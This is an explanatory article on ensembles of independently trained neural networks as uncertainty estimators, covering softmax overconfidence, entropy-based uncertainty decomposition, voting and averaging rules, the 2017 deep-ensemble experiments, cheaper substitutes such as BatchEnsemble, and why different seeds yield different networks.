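# Ensembles of independently trained neural networks for uncertainty estimates and safety-relevant decisions

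## How an ensemble predicts and how its disagreement measures uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. Here the models, called members, are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. People build ensembles partly to improve accuracy. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) used groups of similar networks to reduce the errors that remained after they had tuned a single one. They classified the paper as fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that keeps a system working when one of its parts fails. People also build ensembles to detect unreliable predictions. If the members give different outputs for the same input, the prediction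 is probably unreliable, and a machine can stop or a doctor can check the prediction before an error does harm.

### Why one network's confidence is a poor warning

A single network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes computes one score per class. A function called the softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Users commonly read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence, so a low value looks like a warning signal.

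Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. None of the ten classes contains digits, so every possible answer was wrong. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.800 on the house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

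The new photographs of cats and trucks are in distribution, while the house numbers are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data in source or kind.

Part of the problem comes from the softmax, which must divide 100% among the listed classes and has no option for "none of these". Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a large family of networks, the problem gets worse as inputs move farther from the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region. The gap between the top score and the others then grows in proportion to the factor, and the softmax pushes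 the top probability towards 1, even though scaling the input adds no evidence for that class. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

The theorem requires the mild condition that no two classes have identical coefficients in the region, and it applies to inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot be scaled this way. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The network still gave a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

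It is less clear how much of the failure on real images comes from this kind of extrapolation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that extrapolation contributes less than the overlap between unfamiliar and familiar inputs in the network's last layer. They also point out that softmax confidence has modest success at picking out unfamiliar inputs, which fits the drop from 0.949 to 0.800. So confidence gives some warning on average, but it is close to useless for an individual house number.

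Training can lower this confidence. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalised confident outputs on them and on the nearby images that produced the highest confidence, average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.263. It stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from other classes that look much more like the training data. The general problem is still open, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) compares eight remedies, including the one from Hein and colleagues.

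A network's confidence can be a poor signal of uncertainty even on familiar data. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose median confidence exceeds 0.99999, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports a standard image network that classifies an 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score them

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that a model that outputs probabilities expresses uncertainty about the answer but "pretends full certainty" about the probabilities themselves. An output of 0.8 for "cat" may reflect many similar training images, four fifths of which were cats, or an extrapolation with no similar image behind it, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

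Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with a fair coin, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the set-up. A blurred scan is irreducibly ambiguous for anyone who has only that scanner, but a sharper scanner would resolve some of the ambiguity. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

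Each network in an ensemble produces its own probability distribution for an input, and the spread among these distributions is a candidate measure of epistemic uncertainty. The spread usually comes from differences in the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. In a deep ensemble, the most common type, the networks share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their seeds.

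Whether an uncertainty estimate is any good is a question for measurement, and a handful of scores recur throughout the literature.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, though the result depends on the choice of bins. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

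Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Both scores measure calibration and informativeness together, and lower is better. If a model puts 0.9995 on the wrong one of two classes, the log loss is about 11 bits and the Brier score, summed over both classes, is 1.998 out of a possible 2. If it puts 0.6 on the wrong class, the log loss is 1.3 bits and the Brier score is 0.72. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate an average.

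AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The confidence of Hein and colleagues' network separated familiar photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.850, but 78% of the house numbers still passed the threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be fairly high even when the one threshold a safety application has to pick lets through many unfamiliar inputs.

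The system refers a case to a human or to a fallback system when uncertainty exceeds the chosen threshold. A system could avoid all mistakes by referring every case, but it would then decide none itself. Researchers therefore plot the error on the cases the system kept against the share it referred.

### Four ways to combine the members

Suppose each member of an ensemble gives a probability that an action is dangerous. The most common rule is to average the probabilities and act on the mean. In a majority vote, each member turns its probability into a verdict, and the most common verdict wins. A veto blocks the action if any member's verdict is "danger". A fourth rule uses a score where higher is better, such as the probability of safety or an expected reward. It subtracts k times the standard deviation across members from the mean score, so disagreement lowers the result.

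These rules can give different results for the same outputs. In the table, a verdict of danger means a probability above 0.5, and k is 1.

| Rule | Danger probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.95, 0.95 | Danger probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.65: block | 0.27: allow |
| Majority vote | 3 to 2 for safe: allow | 4 to 1 for safe: allow |
| Veto by any member | block | block |
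| Mean safety minus one standard deviation | 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11: block | 0.73 − 0.34 = 0.39: block |

In the first column, if the danger is real, the vote gives the wrong answer because it ignores the difference between a member that barely leans towards safe and one that is nearly sure of danger. The average takes that difference into account. In the second column, the average allows an action that one member rates as almost certainly dangerous. Subtracting k standard deviations blocks the action at k = 1, but at k = 0.5 the score would be 0.56 and the action would go ahead. The mathematics does not determine k. Gillis and Trappenberg note that one can also average the raw scores from before the softmax instead of the probabilities. In the first column, this raises the danger estimate from 0.65 to 0.74.

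A veto is the most cautious of the four, but it causes more false alarms. If each of five members independently flags 2% of harmless inputs, the veto blocks 9.6% of those inputs.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of rule. If a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At that threshold, every rule in the table blocks both actions. The calculation is only as reliable as the calibration of the probabilities, which is again a problem on unfamiliar inputs.

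### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

To decide on referrals one needs a number for how uncertain the ensemble is, and preferably one number for each kind of uncertainty. The standard approach uses Shannon entropy. For a distribution p over classes k,

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k).

With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have probability 0.5. If pₘ is the distribution predicted by member m and q is the average of all M distributions, the total uncertainty is H(q), the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

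The remainder turns out to have a meaning of its own. Since q(k) is the average of the pₘ(k), one can write the total as

H(q) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ q(k).

Subtracting the average member entropy from this leaves

H(q) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ [pₘ(k) / q(k)].

For each member, the inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the member's distribution equals the average. The remainder, called mutual information, is therefore zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a label from its distribution. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning which member we picked would reduce the uncertainty about the label. *Decomposition of Uncertainty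 in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) set out this split for networks with uncertain weights, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) give the version for a finite ensemble in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

Three two-class cases show how it behaves.

| Members' outputs | Total | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
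|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half are certain of one class, half of the other | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All give 0.999 to the same wrong class | 0.01 bit | 0.01 bit | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both of the first two rows, so the average alone can't tell them apart. The first row looks like a coin toss, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. In the second row the members contradict one another, so at least half of them must be wrong, and more data would probably resolve the disagreement.

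The last row is the dangerous case because both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero, so no threshold on either will refer the input without also referring nearly every other input. Disagreement can reveal only errors that the members do not share, so the ensemble has the same problem here as the single network with the house numbers.

Most real inputs fall somewhere in between. For the five danger probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.95, the total is 0.93 bits, of which 0.71 is mean member entropy and 0.22 is mutual information. If half the members give 0.45 and the other half 0.55, their predicted labels split evenly, but the mutual information is below 0.01 bit because the distributions hardly differ. Counting differing labels would give maximal disagreement. When the members predict a quantity rather than a class, variance replaces entropy. The total variance is the average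 of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means, and this second term is the epistemic part.

A single uncertainty score also doesn't show which classes the model is confusing. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, observe that the same mutual information can come from confusion between two harmless classes or between a harmless and a critical one. They use the same model outputs to split it approximately into one share per class, which is the variance of that class's probability across samples divided by twice its mean. Their main test used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes. Instead of a trained ensemble, they used a single network with randomly sampled weights, run 30 times per image. They measured how often the model classified a severe case as mild among the images it did not refer. Referring patients by the shares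 of the severe classes cut this error, summarised over all referral rates, by 34.7% compared with referring them by mutual information.

Hofman and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They derive one such split for each way of scoring predictions and find that none was best for every task. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the best measure for referral was the one that matched the error the user wanted to reduce.

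*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) separates variation caused by the randomness of training from variation caused by which examples happened to be in the training set. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so its disagreement reflects only the first. To estimate the second, Jain and Bates randomly reweighted the training set several times and trained a full ensemble on each version. For CIFAR-10, they used ten versions with ten networks each. Across four tasks (two sets of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles), the variation from the data was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the variation from training. They conclude that deep ensembles capture the larger share. This is reassuring, but their theory assumes that the network can represent the true relationship, and reweighting cannot produce a kind of example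 that the original data lack. Whether disagreement measures lack of knowledge is still in dispute.

### When voting helps

The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Let five members each err on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three err together, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or 0.86%. Five mediocre voters make one good one. The gain grows with numbers: 21 independent voters who each err 30% of the time produce a wrong majority in about 2.6% of cases.

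Majority voting improves accuracy when the members err independently and each is right more often than wrong. If five independent members each err 60% of the time, the majority errs 68% of the time, which is worse than a single member. An ensemble may be right more often than wrong on average but not on one class of unusual inputs, and such inputs tend to be the ones that matter for safety.

The errors must also be independent, and small departures from independence can greatly increase the ensemble's error rate. For example, each of the five members might still be wrong on 10% of inputs, but with half of those errors coming from a common failure that makes all five wrong on the same 5% of inputs. On the remaining inputs, the members err independently at a rate of 5.3%, which brings each member's total to 10%. The majority is then wrong on about 5.1% of inputs, 5% from the common failure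 and about 0.13% from coincidental errors. That is six times the rate for independent voters with the same individual error rate. Even with a thousand members, the majority would still be wrong on 5% of inputs. A veto does not help either, because all five members miss a danger once in 20 cases, compared with once in 100,000 if their errors were independent.

Averages obey a similar law. Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances and divides by M²:

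Var(average) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²] / M² = σ² × [1 + (M − 1)r] / M.

With r = 0 this is σ²/M, the familiar benefit of averaging independent measurements. In general the average is as steady as one taken over

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent members, which one can call the effective number of voters. As M grows it approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Correlation r | Effective number, M = 5 | Effective number, M = 50 | Upper limit |
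|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

In the example with the common failure, the correlation between two members' errors is 0.47, so the five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding a sixth or a fiftieth member would then contribute almost nothing, and making the members less alike would be a better use of the budget.

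The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from member to member. If every member overestimates a quantity by 10, the average also overestimates it by 10, whatever r is. An ensemble's r can also change with the inputs. It has to be estimated from cases with known answers, which usually come from the same source as the training data. Members that fail on different familiar inputs may well fail together on an unfamiliar one, and the effective number of members on that input would then be lower than the number measured beforehand.

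## The 2017 deep-ensemble experiments on unfamiliar images

The claim that ensembles can recognise unfamiliar inputs rests largely on experiments by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained several ordinary networks and averaged the predictions, and they described the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published at a conference in 2017. The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Bayesian networks are often slower to train and harder to implement, and the researchers wanted a method that needed almost no change to normal practice.

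### The recipe

Each network trains on a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If 70% of the images of a certain kind show a cat, the network minimises its average log loss or Brier score on them when it assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the loss were one minus the probability of the true class, the best output would be 1, and training would reward overconfidence. Most classifiers already train on log loss, so they need no change to meet this requirement.

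It does change regression, where the network predicts a quantity. Such networks usually output one number and train on squared error, which gives no estimate of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimise

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

for each true value y. A larger variance makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. For a single example the best variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to report a high variance for the kinds of input on which it tends to be far off.

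Each network trained on the full dataset. Many older ensembles use bagging instead, where each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the N available. On average, such a sample contains a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of the distinct examples, or about 63% for large N. Bagging made the results worse in these experiments, probably because deep networks do better with more data. Random starting weights and a random order of examples made the members different enough without bagging, since training can settle on many different solutions.

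An optional step is adversarial training. For each training example, the computer finds the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss, and adds the changed copy to the training data:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The default ε in adversarial training is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixels that run from 0 to 255. Adversarial training encourages the network to give similar predictions for nearly identical inputs. It helped on handwritten digits for every ensemble size, but on house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and on the regression tasks it made no significant difference.

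The default ensemble has five members. A classifier averages their probabilities. In regression, each member gives a bell curve, and the ensemble replaces the mixture of the curves with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

μ* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*².

If five members predict 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 11 and its variance is 1.8, of which 1 comes from the members' own variances and 0.8 from their disagreement.

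An ensemble can badly underestimate its uncertainty if its networks don't learn a variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained five networks on squared error and used only the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. When predicting songs' release years, intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained only 20%. The networks' predictions were much closer to one another than to the true years. Networks that also learned a variance gave well-calibrated intervals on the same task.

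### Tests with letters, house numbers and dogs

The experiments mainly compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout. This method trains one network while randomly switching off some of its units, keeps doing so at prediction time, and averages the results of many runs.

In the first test on unfamiliar images, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and then tested them on letters. The best response to a letter was to spread the probability over all ten digits. Ensembles and dropout both gave confident predictions on new digits, as they should. On letters, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose with the number of members, much faster than the entropy under dropout. Dropout still gave nearly certain answers for some letters.

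They found the same pattern when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, the reverse of the setup used by Hein and colleagues. In a third test, they trained on the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and tested on its other categories. Larger ensembles were again less certain about the unfamiliar images. Dogs resemble other animals much more than digits resemble trucks, so this was the hardest of the three tests. All three results are histograms of entropy and confidence, which show the direction of the effect but not how many unfamiliar images a given threshold would catch.

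The fourth test more closely resembled a practical decision. The digit classifiers received a mixture of digits and letters, and the experimenters kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, as a system that refers uncertain cases to a human would. Every letter that passed counted as an error. For example, if 1,000 correctly classified digits and 100 letters pass, accuracy is about 91%. With dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because the networks still classified letters with high confidence. The ensembles were considerably more accurate at the same thresholds. The exact accuracy depends on the proportion of letters in the mixture, and in a real application nobody knows the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in advance.

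In the appendix, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sorted the letters by how much the ensemble members disagreed. The members agreed most on I and some versions of J, which look like the digit 1. They had all learned from the same images that a single vertical stroke is a 1, so they gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. A larger ensemble would not have helped with this shared error. Disagreement was high on letters that look unlike any digit, so the ensemble was detecting visual difference from the training images. That is only a rough substitute for detecting that an input belongs to none of the known classes.

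### Accuracy by ensemble size

The researchers measured how the benefit of an ensemble grows with the number of networks on familiar ImageNet photographs. The error in the table is the share of photographs for which the top-ranked class was wrong.

| Networks | Error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

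Adding a second network achieves about half of the total reduction in error, and an ensemble of five achieves 88% of it. The log loss uses natural logarithms, so its fall from 0.959 to 0.789 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class rose from 38% to 45%.

The log losses closely fit the pattern of the earlier formula for averages, with a shared part of about 0.77 that stays constant and a part of about 0.19 that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. By rough extrapolation, an infinitely large ensemble would have a log loss only about 0.02 lower than that of ten networks.

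Detection of unfamiliar images levels off in a similar way. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compares ensembles of five and ten members on five sets of unfamiliar images, using a detection score based on the range of the members' predictions. Doubling the ensemble raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.010 on every set, such as from 0.943 to 0.953 on house numbers.

### How the claim has fared

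In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what was probably the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The distorted photographs kept their correct labels, so, unlike with the letters, they could measure accuracy and calibration directly. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy under distortion, and at the stronger levels they also had the lowest calibration error. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce the same gain at medium to strong distortion.

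The benchmark also showed that good calibration on familiar data can disappear on shifted data. Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a constant, which the user chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on a held-out set. It worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased. On shifted MNIST digits, an approximate Bayesian network did much better than ensembles, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. Most methods also gave confident answers when Ovadia and colleagues tested the digit classifiers on letters.

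Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol in a smaller comparison, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, with networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the strongest level of distortion, accuracy was 55.8% for one network and 57.5% for a deep ensemble, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 32 percentage points to 21. Despite this improvement, a user who trusted the ensemble's confidence on these images would still be badly misled. For separating images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.924. With a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the share of the other group misclassified fell from 32% to 20%.

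The broadest recent test is in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty estimation and uses it to compare 23 methods. One task was selective prediction on familiar images, where the system refers its most uncertain cases and is scored on its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all referral rates. The other task was telling familiar from unfamiliar images, scored by AUROC. Unfamiliar images were called "near" if they resembled the training classes and "far" if they did not. For ImageNet, the far sets were photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals.

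| Method | ImageNet: selective | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: selective | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| One network, feature density | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
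| Same ten networks, range score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

In selective prediction, the single network did almost as well as the ensemble. On ImageNet it scored 0.927 against the ensemble's 0.935, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues describe it as highly competitive. Familiar images that a network gets wrong are often ambiguous, and ordinary softmax confidence already reflects much of that ambiguity. On CIFAR-10 the single network was only 0.007 short of a perfect score, and the ensemble more than halved that shortfall. Some of the ensemble's gain must come from higher accuracy before it refers any cases, rather than from a better choice of which cases to refer.

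The ensemble's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar images. On far ImageNet images it raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820. On near images the gain was only 0.006, and a single network with temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. This is worrying for safety, because a confident error is most likely when a new kind of object resembles a known one, as the letter I resembles the digit 1.

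The ImageNet ensemble was a weaker version of the original recipe because all ten members began from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from different random weights, the gain on near images was larger, from 0.872 to 0.901. The gain on far images was 0.016, about as large as the variation between runs of the single network.

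The method of scoring disagreement mattered about as much as having ten networks. The last row of the table uses the same trained networks as the row above it but applies the range score. For each class, this score takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. It then considers every distribution that fits within these ranges and measures the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them. One member that disagrees with the rest can widen a range considerably, whereas averaging would dilute its effect. On far CIFAR-10 images, switching to the range score raised the AUROC by 0.024, more than going from one network to ten had.

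Hofman, Damke and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a system repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples humans should label next. If disagreement measures a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce, it should be a good guide to which examples to choose. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did clearly better than a single network, but they matched the single network's best strategy even when they chose examples at random, so most of their advantage came from being better classifiers. Total uncertainty worked at least as well as the epistemic part alone. On two tabular datasets, most methods did worse than a single network that chose at random. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the uncertainty estimates rather than the idea of using uncertainty to choose examples, since such a strategy can only be as good as its estimates.

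### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M full networks needs M times the memory and computation of one network, both in training and for every prediction. Because the members never interact, they can train at the same time on different machines, which shortens training without lowering its cost. In the *probly* benchmark, training on ImageNet took about 3 hours on one graphics processor for a single model and about 25 hours for an ensemble. Training on CIFAR-10 took half an hour for a single model and 5 hours for an ensemble. This is practical for small image classifiers but becomes a serious obstacle when one network already strains the budget or when a system must respond in real time.

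The feature-density method in the table replaces the ensemble with a single network. It models where each class's training images lie in the network's last layers, and treats an input as unfamiliar if it falls outside these regions. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, yet they rate this method and similar ones as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation. The benchmark supports that rating on CIFAR-10, where the method matched the ensemble, but not on near ImageNet images, where its score fell to 0.681.

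New methods often look better in their inventors' own tests. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports that a single-network method called MoDEX scored 91.6 out of 100 at detecting house numbers, against 84.8 for an ensemble of five. They were practically equal on CIFAR-100 images, and the ensemble was slightly better at detecting its own misclassifications. Nobody outside the team appears to have checked the result yet. Another single-network method, from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, had an AUROC between 0.826 and 0.907 in its own paper, but only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 in the *probly* benchmark, which used a different setting.

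Other substitutes keep several members but let them share weights. The best known is BatchEnsemble. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and each member m has two short vectors, rₘ and sₘ. The member's own weights are

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. In other words, the member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. Ten separate layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs hold 10 million weights. A BatchEnsemble layer of ten members holds 1 million shared weights plus 10 × 2,000 individual ones, which is only 2% more than a single network. The saving in computation is smaller, since each member still has to process the input, although all of them can do so in one parallel pass.

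Rescaling, however, allows much less variety than separate training. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaved almost exactly like one network on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on house numbers was 0.888, slightly below the single network's. Its members' disagreement on house numbers, by a measure related to mutual information, was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a separate study of small networks trained on MNIST, the four BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost never predicted different digits, even on unfamiliar images, so their agreement was not a sign of reliability.

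Results from the *probly* benchmark are consistent with this. BatchEnsemble scored below the single network on all three ImageNet measures and was close to it on CIFAR-10. An ensemble with more sharing, whose ten members shared everything except the last layer, did far worse at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, although it did as well as the single network in selective prediction. Members that share their features base their predictions on the same representation of an unfamiliar image, so those predictions have little room to differ.

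These findings conflict with the original BatchEnsemble paper, which reported competitive results on images. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to the original work's larger networks and much longer training, but they did not test BatchEnsemble at that scale.

BatchEnsemble has performed better on data other than images. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series, including census records, house prices and daily temperatures. BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty, and sometimes beat them, with 16% to 26% of the parameters. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that members struggle to diverge in image networks because these networks reuse the same weights across a picture, but acknowledge that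 this cannot explain the failure on MNIST, where the networks did not reuse weights in this way.

Even when BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble were about equally accurate, the amount of disagreement among their members could differ greatly. In one test, Blørstad and colleagues removed Californian districts with extreme values of two influential features from the training data and put them in the test set. Both ensembles predicted house prices there with a mean squared error of about 0.03 (on prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1), roughly a ninth of the single network's error. The variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. These increases correctly indicated that the data had changed, but both ensembles overstated their errors on average, the deep ensemble by more than a factor of ten. A threshold tuned for one method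 would therefore select very different cases for referral if someone switched to the other to save memory.

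## Why different seeds produce different networks

The members of a deep ensemble are trained on identical data and differ only through the randomness of training. This randomness still matters after hours of training because the data do not fully determine the network.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.8 with D = 2. The two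 settings fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 40% of the population will be infected at once at the epidemic's peak, and the second predicts 8%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Researchers often picture training a neural network with millions of weights as a descent through a landscape. Each point in the landscape is one setting of all the weights, and its height is the loss, which measures the error on the training examples. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill in small steps. The landscape has many valleys, called basins, and the solutions in different basins, called modes, can fit the training data equally well.

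Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. Ensemble members with very different weights could therefore still compute the same function, and only comparing their predictions can show whether they differ.

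### Separate runs compared with a single run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks' weights and predictions in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained three image networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The networks came from three sources. Some were checkpoints, which are copies saved at different times during one training run. Others were sampled around a finished solution, for example by moving its weights in a random direction. Another sampling method, the diagonal Gaussian, draws each weight separately from a bell curve fitted to that weight's recent values in training, much as common approximations to Bayesian neural networks do. The rest came from separate training runs with different starting weights.

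Fort and colleagues measured diversity as the share of test images on which two networks predict different labels, divided by the error rate. The division is necessary because inaccurate networks tend to disagree simply because they make many mistakes. Two networks that are each 90% accurate and differ on 8% of the images have a diversity of 0.8.

Checkpoints from one run made similar predictions. Networks sampled around a solution also made predictions similar to that solution's, even when their weights were far from it, and they lost more accuracy as their predictions diverged from it. Separate runs gave the best combination of accuracy and diversity on all three datasets, with a larger advantage for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

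Fort and colleagues constructed curved paths between the basins of separately trained networks, and accuracy stayed nearly constant along these paths. The predictions still changed, so networks with nearly the same accuracy can misclassify different images.

The differences were also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among their predictions, which equals the mutual information discussed earlier up to a constant factor.

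| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along five main directions of training | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

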